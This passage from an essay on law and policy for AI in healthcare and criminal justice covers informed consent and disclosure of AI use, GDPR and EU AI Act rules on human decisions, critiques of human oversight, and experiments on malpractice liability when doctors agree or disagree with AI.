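Patients start with a stronger right than defendants do. Under the doctrine of informed consent, a doctor must explain a proposed treatment, its significant risks and the alternatives, and a competent patient may then refuse. Some US states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, while others require only what a reasonable doctor would disclose. A patient who sues over inadequate disclosure must usually also show that the missing information would have changed the decision and that the treatment caused harm.

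In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the law professor I. Glenn Cohen concluded that existing US law generally doesn't require doctors to disclose that AI helped them reach a recommendation. Doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and conversations with colleagues, and nobody expects them to list these. He allowed for possible exceptions if the patient asks, if the system is especially opaque, if it plays an outsized part in the decision, or if the hospital uses it to save money rather than improve care.

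The comparison with other tools is persuasive for many uses. In *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, an interview study in heart care, an AI developer argued that patients don't need to know when a doctor consults a book or the internet. Software that interprets ECGs has been part of ordinary care for decades, and few patients hear about it. A hospital that disclosed every algorithm would produce a long form that hardly anyone would read.

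However, software, unlike a book, can determine how closely a doctor looks at a particular patient. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the software's score determined whether one radiologist or two read a woman's mammogram. A radiologist made every final decision, but the AI had a large role in her care, arguably large enough for Cohen's exception to apply. Whether a human makes the final decision is therefore a poor test of whether patients should know about the software.

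### State laws and the exemption for human review

Some US states have added their own rules. California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that a clinic produces with generative AI. The clinic must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't cover AI-generated advice that goes only to the doctor.

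The evidence from diagnosis doesn't support the exemption's premise that a clinician's review makes the AI's involvement unimportant. In the first Lahore trial, errors in the AI's advice misled even doctors trained in AI, so a patient can receive an AI's mistake with a doctor's approval. A better argument for the exemption is that the doctor has taken responsibility for the message, and the patient knows whom to ask about it.

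A 2025 Texas law, SB 1188, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell their patients that they use it. Doing one doesn't remove the duty to do the other. An Illinois law from the same year comes closer to real consent, because therapists who record or transcribe sessions with AI must first explain its purpose in writing and get the client's agreement.

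### What patients want, and how they react

Patients differ in how much they want to know. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said of his doctor, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Physicians were divided too. Many participants in the heart-care study considered openness essential for trust, but some patients cared only about getting the right result. These studies show the range of opinion but don't measure how common each view is.

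Patients may not get the chance to express a preference. Three ophthalmologists who had used AI in practice said their patients did not know about it because it ran in the background, according to *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support*.

Experiments show that people think less of a doctor when they are told the doctor uses AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a fictitious doctor. Some read nothing about AI, while others read that the doctor used it for one of three purposes.

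| AI use mentioned | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Each of the three kinds of AI use lowered every rating, by amounts that did not differ significantly. People seem to have been reacting to what AI use suggests about the doctor, because if they had mainly feared a wrong diagnosis, they should have minded AI in the doctor's paperwork much less.

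Reis, Choi and colleagues found the same reaction in a follow-up study, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026). They showed 1,030 US adults advertisements for family doctors. About half the participants saw doctors who said they used AI for diagnosis and treatment, and the rest saw doctors who said they never did. Participants judged the doctors who used AI less warm and less competent. They were also less willing to book an appointment or follow the treatment plan, and more likely to want a second opinion. The doctor's age, gender and race made little difference. Participants under 45 reacted more strongly on most measures, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

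The comparison with doctors who "never" use AI probably makes the penalty look larger, because a promise not to use AI may itself attract people. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, trust was highest when the doctor explicitly ruled out using AI. But the 2025 experiment found a penalty even when the comparison was with doctors who didn't mention AI. All these experiments used invented doctors, and patients who know their own doctor may care less about a single line on AI. Reis and colleagues also point out that an advertisement makes AI use unusually prominent.

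These results weaken the legal argument that a reasonable patient wouldn't want to know about AI use, because they suggest that knowing would change which doctor people choose. They also give doctors a reason to keep quiet, since an honest doctor may lose patients to a colleague who uses the same software and says nothing. A disclosure rule that applied to all doctors would remove most of that disadvantage.

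Lower trust doesn't justify secrecy, because trust that depends on patients' ignorance is fragile. But disclosure could do harm if it led people to avoid care that would have helped them. Saying only that "AI was used" makes this more likely, because the patient still doesn't know whether the software makes mistakes more or less often than the alternative. The second opinions that participants wanted could be useful, provided the next doctor doesn't just consult the same model.

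### Whether patients may refuse AI

Knowing about the software is of limited use to a patient who can't refuse it. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020) that patients should be able to have a human diagnose them and plan their treatment instead. They give three reasons. Doctors help patients work out what they value, which an AI system may do badly. AI can be biased in ways that are hard to detect. And a patient may reasonably worry about how widespread medical AI will affect society, and so not want to take part.

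The last reason is the most unusual, because it would justify refusal even if the AI were more accurate. Patients can already make such choices. A competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, even if refusing is likely to be fatal.

When a patient refuses AI, someone else has to do the work, whereas a hospital isn't obliged to replace a treatment that a patient refuses. In the MASAI trial, radiologists did about 2.07 readings per woman without AI and 1.15 with it. At those rates, if 10,000 out of 100,000 women refused AI, radiologists would have to do about 9,200 additional readings. The programme would still keep 90% of the labour it saved, so it could probably accommodate these refusals, but it would need its old workforce back if most women refused.

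Refusing AI can also harm the patient. Screening with AI found about one more cancer for every 700 women. Some of those cancers may be harmless, but a woman should hear about the difference before she refuses. As models improve, more patients will want the software's opinion without a doctor's changes. Ploug and Holm's argument that patients should control how a diagnosis is made seems to support that request too.

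A right to refuse AI also becomes harder to honour once the AI is built into the scanner or the records system, or if doctors lose the ability to work without it. A hospital that promises patients an alternative would have to make sure enough of its staff keep practising without AI.

### The case for a human decision

Defendants can't refuse a decision, but they might still have a right to have a human make it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contains a limited version of this right. People who defend the right usually appeal to dignity, the importance of giving reasons, or the possibility of mercy.

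The argument from dignity is that a person facing punishment should be heard by someone who can understand what it means to lose years of life. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), add that in a democracy those who judge should be open to judgement themselves. This reasoning is most convincing for criminal sentences, which express society's blame as well as predicting behaviour, and has little force for decisions such as adjusting an insulin dose.

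Many human decision-makers can give reasons and respond to objections, as defenders also say, but the law often lets them avoid doing so. Kentucky's judges could depart from a recommendation by writing "flight risk", and Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials without opening the files. A simple published formula can provide a more exact reason than either. It would be better to demand reasons that the patient or defendant can dispute, whether a human or a formula produces them.

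Mercy is harder to replace, because it means departing from a rule in a case that the people who wrote the rule didn't foresee. But a judge who can be merciful can also be unusually harsh. In Virginia, judges who departed from the risk tool tended to do so more harshly for Black offenders. One answer would be to let judges depart only towards leniency, a one-way limit like the one on Spanish police, who may raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it. That would preserve mercy but stop judges from responding to dangers that the tool had missed.

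Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers four possible grounds for one: accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider harm to society. He finds none of them sufficient, partly because human decisions often have the same faults. He instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

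In statistics, a tool is calibrated if its predictions match what happens. For any predicted risk *s*,

share of people with prediction *s* who go on to offend = *s*

If a tool is calibrated, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk will offend. Calibration is necessary but not enough. About 28% of the Dane County arrestees had a new crime on record, so a tool that gave every one of them a 28% risk would have been perfectly calibrated but useless. The right Huq describes also covers due process, privacy and discrimination.

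Huq's proposal, a right to a well-calibrated decision, fits Loomis's case better than a right to a human decision would. Loomis had a human decision, from a judge who was free to ignore the scores, but he had no way to find out whether they were accurate. A right to a well-calibrated decision would be just as empty if the weights and data stayed secret. Courts would also have to address the problem of selective labels. Huq's argument is weakest where the decision is not mainly a prediction, because even an accurate forecast of reoffending can't settle how much punishment someone deserves.

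Ji argues that offering people a choice between human and machine can be deceptive. "Opting", a term from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, means facing a life-changing and often irreversible decision as one's own, aware of the alternatives one is giving up. Someone can make a choice without opting if a system has already determined which futures look realistic or responsible. Ji calls this the illusion of opting, and says it can arise even when people have many options.

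Ji's standard is very demanding, and many patients would fail to meet it even without AI, because they are frightened or do what the doctor suggests. The argument is also philosophical and doesn't measure how often AI weakens people's choices. It is most useful for major decisions, such as whether to have risky surgery. A patient might formally agree to an AI's recommendation after seeing only the treatments it ranked highly. Consent would mean more if the doctor also explained which treatments the software ranked lower and why.

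Ji adds that people with little money or few trusted advisers are most at risk, because they have less chance to compare the recommendation with other advice and find it harder to recover from a mistake. They may be unable to use a right to refuse AI if a human opinion costs more or takes months longer. Ji therefore wants institutions to record the assumptions behind a recommendation, let people reopen the decision and give them a second chance if it turns out badly. Defendants could use these rights too, because the rights do not depend on having been free to refuse.

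## Laws that require a human decision, and who is blamed for errors

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a limited right to a human decision. It applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

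The word "solely" makes this right easy to avoid. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) points out that the rule doesn't affect courts and child welfare agencies, because a person usually makes the final decision there anyway. Read literally, the word also lets an organisation avoid the rule by adding a person who does nothing. A European insurer could have doctors sign denials without reading them, as Cigna's reportedly did, and say that a doctor had decided. European data protection authorities reject this reading and say in their guidance that human involvement has to be more than a "token gesture".

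### When a score counts as the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, it explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would owe the woman an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision.

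Under this test, a hospital score can count as a decision for one purpose but not another. In the MASAI screening trial, radiologists recalled only 189 of the first 490 women in the highest-risk group, so they did not draw strongly on the score when deciding whom to recall. But the score alone determined whether one or two radiologists read a woman's mammogram. A court would have to decide whether losing the second reader significantly affects her, which is debatable because a second reader rarely finds anything.

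The Spanish study in which radiologists read only a third of the examinations is a clearer case. Nobody read the rest, so Article 22 would apply even without the SCHUFA ruling, if clearing a woman of suspected cancer counts as a significant decision. The ruling fits a hospital less well than a credit agency, because a hospital that runs the software itself can't blame another organisation for the decision, and the patient at least knows whom to ask.

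Police scores fall outside the GDPR. A separate EU directive covers the use of personal data in law enforcement, and Green notes that it similarly restricts solely automated decisions. If courts applied the SCHUFA test to the directive, the risk levels assigned by Spain's VioGén could well count as solely automated decisions, because officers leave about 95% of them unchanged and each level brings compulsory protection.

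The Dane County judge often agreed with the risk tool without having seen its recommendation, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that people draw strongly on a score. To apply the test properly, a court would need to know what the officer or doctor would have decided without the score, which few organisations record.

Some official guidance nevertheless treats decisions as automated if humans agree with the software too often. This could encourage reviewers to override the software just to show that they are involved. Suppose a regulator expects reviewers to change at least 10% of a system's yes/no answers, and the system is wrong in 5% of cases. In 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer would correct all 50 errors but would also have to reverse 50 correct answers to reach 100 changes. The final accuracy would be 95%, the same as without the reviewer.

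### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, tries to make review work through the design of the software. Under Article 14, the maker of a "high-risk" system must build it so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of their own automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
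- stop it safely.

The organisation that uses the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, as this one does, but people who know about a bias can still be swayed by it, as the trained doctors in the first Lahore trial were. The duty to notice malfunctions may be even harder to fulfil, since few people in the heart-sound experiment mentioned that the system had got worse.

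For systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition, Article 14 also forbids anyone to act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police where they consider this disproportionate. Two people who compare the same faces can easily make the same mistake, as in Robert Williams's case, so Detroit's requirement for independent evidence is a better safeguard.

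The act's list of high-risk uses in health includes diagnostic software that needs outside certification as a medical device, the triage of emergency patients, and risk assessment and pricing for health insurance. The list doesn't name private insurers' decisions to deny claims. In policing and justice, it includes tools that estimate someone's risk of reoffending or of becoming a victim of crime, such as VioGén, and tools that help judges establish facts or apply the law. The act also bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. But the act covers only AI, so it may not apply to a simple points formula like the Basque police's EPV-R.

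The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed in May 2026 to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

In ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022), Columbia law professor Talia Gillis points out that laws like the draft act require a human to make the decision but have the algorithm tested as if it decided alone. A tool that is fair by itself can still lead to unfair decisions. For example, a judge who wrongly believes that one group is more dangerous may apply that belief on top of a score that omits group membership, whereas a score that included it might have corrected the belief. Gillis and two colleagues used a formal model to show that removing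 information about group membership can increase disparities when the human is biased. She therefore wants regulators to test the human and the algorithm together.

### Britain, Canada and the meaning of "meaningful"

Britain inherited the GDPR but changed its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The act applies the same test to the police.

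The British test depends on what the human did, so a doctor who reads the whole file and then follows a score closely would probably pass it. The score might still count as a decision under the SCHUFA test, which depends on how much the score mattered. The British act is also more permissive, allowing most automated decisions if the organisation informs people, hears their objections, and lets them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

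Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets its requirements according to the stakes. In the 2021 version that Green quotes, federal decisions with a "high" or "very high" impact must include specific points at which a human can intervene, and "the final decision must be made by a human". The directive doesn't apply to hospitals run by the provinces. It also requires testing the system for bias, but according to ECGI, these tests cover only the algorithm's output.

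None of these rules sets a standard for how well a reviewer must do the job. Washington State's law on government use of face recognition requires "meaningful human review", but its main requirement is that the reviewer have the authority to change the decision, which Cigna's doctors presumably also had.

### Green's case against human oversight

Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts that call for human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by what they require.

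| Demand | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| No "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token human is enough to comply |
| Human discretion | 14 | People tend to override algorithms in harmful ways |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Nobody defines it, and its usual ingredients don't improve decisions |

Those ingredients are the power to disagree, an understanding of how the algorithm works, and independence from its advice. Green argues that judges already have the power to disagree and use it badly. Explanations are supposed to help people understand the algorithm, but they can make people trust wrong advice more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. He also cites a study of live face recognition in London, where police judged the software's matches correct three times as often as they were.

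The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. Organisations adopt a system because it does the job better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its work, so checking can be harder than the original job.

Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight does harm by making people feel safe. When people worried about a tool that scores reports of child neglect, officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, stressed that supervisors had "full discretion" over its recommendations. Green replies that if officials wouldn't trust a tool without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. Even perfect reviewers wouldn't solve the problem if the use itself is unjust, as he believes police use of face recognition is. They would make the tool more accurate and therefore harder to oppose.

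Green's conclusion that people can't reliably perform this oversight role fits the evidence on American judges better than the evidence on doctors. MASAI showed that radiologists and software can work well together, although it didn't test whether the radiologists improved on the software. Green mentions a study in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of their tool's errors. A flawed tool can be worth using if it improves on what people did before, as the dermatology system CORA did for physicians. Green would accept such a tool only after someone had tested it with its users.

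Lawmakers have kept relying on human review since his survey. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the states building rules for government AI that include inventories, impact assessments and human review. Spatola, a social psychologist, fears that review will become "procedural theater". In his research, people who received direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time and then missed even obvious errors.

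### Approval before use

Green would require an agency to justify a tool in two stages before using it. In the first, the agency writes a report showing that the tool is suitable and that any human oversight works. Some uses would be banned. For the others, the right arrangement would depend on how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
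|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly humans; algorithm only if research shows a benefit | Humans only |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly humans; algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Green calls an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests and is open to inspection. Adjusting insulin doses could belong in the bottom-left box, and sentencing with a secret formula belongs in the top-right. If a human and an algorithm will work together, the agency must test the pairing, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the professionals who will use the algorithm, and plan how to monitor the pairing afterwards.

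In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether the agency can use the tool. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where surveillance technology requires city council approval after a public meeting.

Under the first stage of Green's rule, Dane County would have had to wait for the final results of its trial before adopting the risk tool, and would then have had no evidence of a benefit to put in its report.

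Under Green's rule, humans decide alone until someone proves that an algorithm helps. This is safe only if they decide reasonably well, and many bail judges don't. A slow approval process could also keep a useful diagnostic tool from patients for years. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still pursue other reforms. That is true of bail, where a legislature could limit cash bail, but it is less convincing for a hospital that is short of radiologists.

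### What a named decision-maker preserves

The best reply to Green is that catching errors is only one reason to have a human decide. His own article explains the others. Judges, police officers and social workers apply general rules to people whose circumstances the rule-makers didn't foresee. A person can respond to those circumstances, while an algorithm keeps following its fixed rules. The Basque judge did this by noticing that a man was stalking his former wife, a fact the police tool ignored. A named person can also give reasons, and someone who disagrees knows whose decision to appeal. These benefits could remain even if the person rarely spots a wrong score.

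Requiring reasons and allowing appeals protects people less than it seems to. In experiments that Green cites, judges, law students and members of the public who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk than to other considerations, often without realising it. The reasons they gave afterwards might therefore leave out the score's influence. An appeal helps only those who make one, and only after the decision has already harmed them. Most denials in Medicare Advantage are never appealed.

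The EDPS, an EU privacy regulator, supports parts of both arguments. Like Green, it warns that human oversight can give false security and legitimise defective systems, and it recommends public evaluation and approval before an organisation uses a system. But it still supports human oversight as one safeguard among several. It also wants organisations to explain decisions well enough for people to challenge them, and to provide clear ways to appeal.

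Naming a person as the decision-maker may preserve little human judgement in a badly run organisation. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but some managers discouraged or prohibited this. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices sent to welfare recipients, but their targets were based on the number of notices rather than their accuracy, and many staff didn't check them properly.

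The EDPS therefore adopts four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information, real freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers lacked real freedom to override, and Robodebt's targets undermined the last condition. A law can more easily give reviewers the power to override than make their employers welcome overrides.

### The moral crumple zone

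A named decision-maker is also easy to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology, even if they had little control over it. The EDPS gives a related example from 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been watching television on her phone, but investigators also found that Uber's system did too little to make sure she was paying attention.

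After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the technology companies involved blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said face recognition hadn't failed. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to use a poorly tested system that the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time.

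The detective was in a moral crumple zone, but he still deserved some of the blame because he left serious weaknesses in the evidence out of his warrant application. The danger is that an organisation will punish one person and keep the arrangement that made the mistake likely.

Contracts can have the same effect. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death in which the developer of a tool that screens for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

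Johns Hopkins researchers found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Two experiments tested how AI affects the blame a radiologist receives. In the first, published in the journal NEJM AI in June 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. One radiologist had missed a brain bleed and another a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the comparison groups for the brain bleed case.

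| What participants read about AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and how often its "all clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. The share of people siding with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher when an AI had found the bleed than when no AI was used, and 23 points higher than when the AI had also missed it. The six-point gap between no AI and an AI that missed the bleed could be due to chance, if the groups were about the same size. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, again a larger share than when it hadn't.

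Learning the AI's error rate made participants more lenient. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people assume AI is always right until someone tells them otherwise.

The second experiment, from March 2026, used the brain bleed case again, with 282 participants. The AI flagged the scan in every version. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. The share was 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. Reading the scan first is a form of cognitive forcing. It takes radiologists more time, but it may protect them in court even if it doesn't make them more accurate.

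These were individual answers to short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together, which could make the effect smaller or larger.

Radiologists still have a clear incentive to follow the AI's flags. If they order another test after the AI flags a scan, the worst likely result is that the test was unnecessary, but if they dismiss the flag and are wrong, it becomes evidence against them. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that radiologists have too much to lose by disagreeing with the AI, and that patients suffer anxiety and needless follow-up as a result.

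Radiologists are therefore under pressure to accept the AI's flags, including the false ones. They aren't under the same pressure to accept an "all clear" that they doubt, because they are unlikely to be sued over an additional test. In some places the pressure could help, for example by making panels like those in the ScreenTrustCAD trial slower to dismiss the AI's flags.

A study of treatment decisions suggests that the effect extends beyond alarms and beyond the United States. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people in 2023 and 2024 to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. The doctor had given either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and an AI had recommended either the same dose or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably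 careful doctor could have made the same decision. The study included German physicians because courts in Germany rely on medical experts rather than juries.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
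| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Whichever dose the doctor chose, every group rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had agreed, though two of the six differences could easily be due to chance. Among US adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law needn't stop doctors from using AI. The same ratings suggest that the law could also discourage doctors from overruling AI, which human oversight sometimes requires.

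### The doctors' proposal

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to move some of this risk away from doctors. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the group's October 2026 framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Such clauses settle in advance who pays if a patient sues.

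In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, it also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants it to be responsible for the harmful errors that result.

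The proposal is most persuasive when the doctor could not have caught the mistake. For example, an AI system might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor might be unable to check which results it used. Making the developer or hospital pay for that error might make the next patient safer, but making the doctor pay would not.

But the protection might not help the radiologists in the mock trials, because the AI was right in those cases and the radiologist was wrong, so the product didn't injure anyone. Depending on its wording, such a law could even increase the pressure to agree with the AI, because it would protect doctors who followed bad advice but not those who rejected good advice. It is also in some tension with the AMA's view that physicians must stay "in the loop". Parsons and Rodman defended the doctor's role by arguing that someone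 has to be accountable, and that argument weakens as doctors become less liable for what they approve.

The demand for performance data avoids this problem. A doctor who knows how often a system raises false alarms can better judge when to overrule it, and the same figures could help the doctor explain that decision to a jury.

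## What makes a review effective: the cases compared

A doctor can use accuracy data to see how often a system is wrong. Whether its mistakes affect a patient or a defendant also depends on the reviewer, and reviewers work under very different conditions.

| Case | What the reviewer can know that the system doesn't | Time per case | Power to override | Cost of disagreeing | Feedback on outcomes | Typical failure |
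|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Little, since both read the images | Short; often 5,000 or more examinations a year | Full | A dismissed flag may count against the radiologist in court | Biopsies after recalls; missed cancers appear up to two years later | Missing cancers the software didn't mark |
| Heart sounds (experiment) | Nothing | Unlimited replays | Full | None | None | Not noticing that the system is failing |
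| Language models (Lahore trial) | Nothing beyond the written case | About 12 minutes | Full | None | None | Accepting planted errors |
| Insurance denials (Cigna) | The patient's file, if the doctor opens it | 1.2 seconds on average | Full on paper | More work, and a bill for the employer | Only if the patient appeals | Signing without checking |
| Bail in US courts | The police account, the lawyers' arguments | 3–7 minutes in Dane County | Full | Public blame if a released defendant offends | Only about released defendants | Overrides no better than chance |
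| VioGén | What neighbours and relatives say, if the officer asks | An interview, then up to 72 hours for changes | Upwards only | More patrols and checks | Attacks that come to police attention | Accepting a level that is too low |
| Face recognition | Where the suspect was, if the detective checks | Days to months | Full | Possibly losing the only lead | Rare, unless a case collapses | Comparing the same face again |

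Almost all these reviewers could overrule the software, so that power can't explain why some reviews worked better than others. The reviewer's ability to get other information explains more. A reviewer who has only the evidence the software used must interpret it better than the software does to catch its mistakes, which gets harder as software improves. But a detective who checks a suspect's alibi can catch a false facial recognition match without being good at comparing faces.

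### Why doctors follow advice that judges reject

Part of the contrast between doctors and judges comes from what researchers count. In experiments on doctors, researchers usually plant wrong advice and count how many doctors follow it. In court studies, they count every departure from the advice, good or bad, because nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. The same people can therefore seem too trusting by the first measure and too resistant by the second. For example, physicians using the dermatology system CORA abandoned a correct answer in 35% of the decisions where CORA was wrong, and kept a wrong answer in 36% of those where it was right.

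The tasks also differ. A diagnosis usually has a right answer, and the output of software that is usually right is good evidence of what that answer is. A bail recommendation combines a prediction with a policy about how many people to jail, so a judge can believe the prediction and still reject the recommendation.

Blame probably matters too, since judges risk it when they release someone but not when they detain someone. They also hear about releases that went badly but never about unnecessary detentions. Spanish police work in criminal justice too, but they rarely change VioGén's rating, so the divide is not simply between medicine and law.

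Professional standing may also help. A judge expects to exercise independent judgement and doesn't need a manager's approval for a bail decision, whereas an insurer's medical director works for an employer with targets. But standing isn't enough to protect reviewers from bad advice, since even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion they were given was wrong.

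Laboratory experiments exaggerate doctors' deference to algorithms in some ways, because the doctors can't examine the patient or phone a colleague, and no patient suffers if they are wrong. But the laboratory setting can't fully explain why doctors defer more than judges. Swedish family doctors accepted 36 of 77 wrong ECG diagnoses in ordinary practice, and laboratory volunteers predicting defendants' behaviour changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's. Nobody has given doctors and judges the same task under the same conditions, so how much each factor contributes is a matter of judgement.

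### When people improve on the system

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that the reviewer's own ability matters a great deal. Human-AI pairs fell short of the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but this conceals opposite results:

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| Human better than AI | +0.46 |
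| AI better than human | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be due to chance) |

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that tested people on several tasks, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to always follow it. At identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which means they corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

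This is a problem for human oversight, because organisations usually buy software that outperforms their staff. Dividing the task between the human and the AI might help. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three of the 106 experiments gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task. Their results were slightly positive on average, but three experiments are too few to show whether this approach works.

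The October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers generative AI, found that human-AI pairs did better when they divided the work, compared with both humans alone and the better of the human or the AI alone. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test, since experiments with divided work may also differ in other ways. The MASAI trial fits the pattern because its software was used mainly to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram.

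Healthcare studies often don't show whether the doctor improves on the software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 reported positive results. But of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. Most of the 140 measured short-term performance rather than what happened to patients.

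### Four conditions for a reviewer

Conditions on the reviewer can help explain why a particular review fails. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if they have:

- causal power, meaning that they can change the system's output or its effects;
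- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough to recognise a risk and what would avert it;
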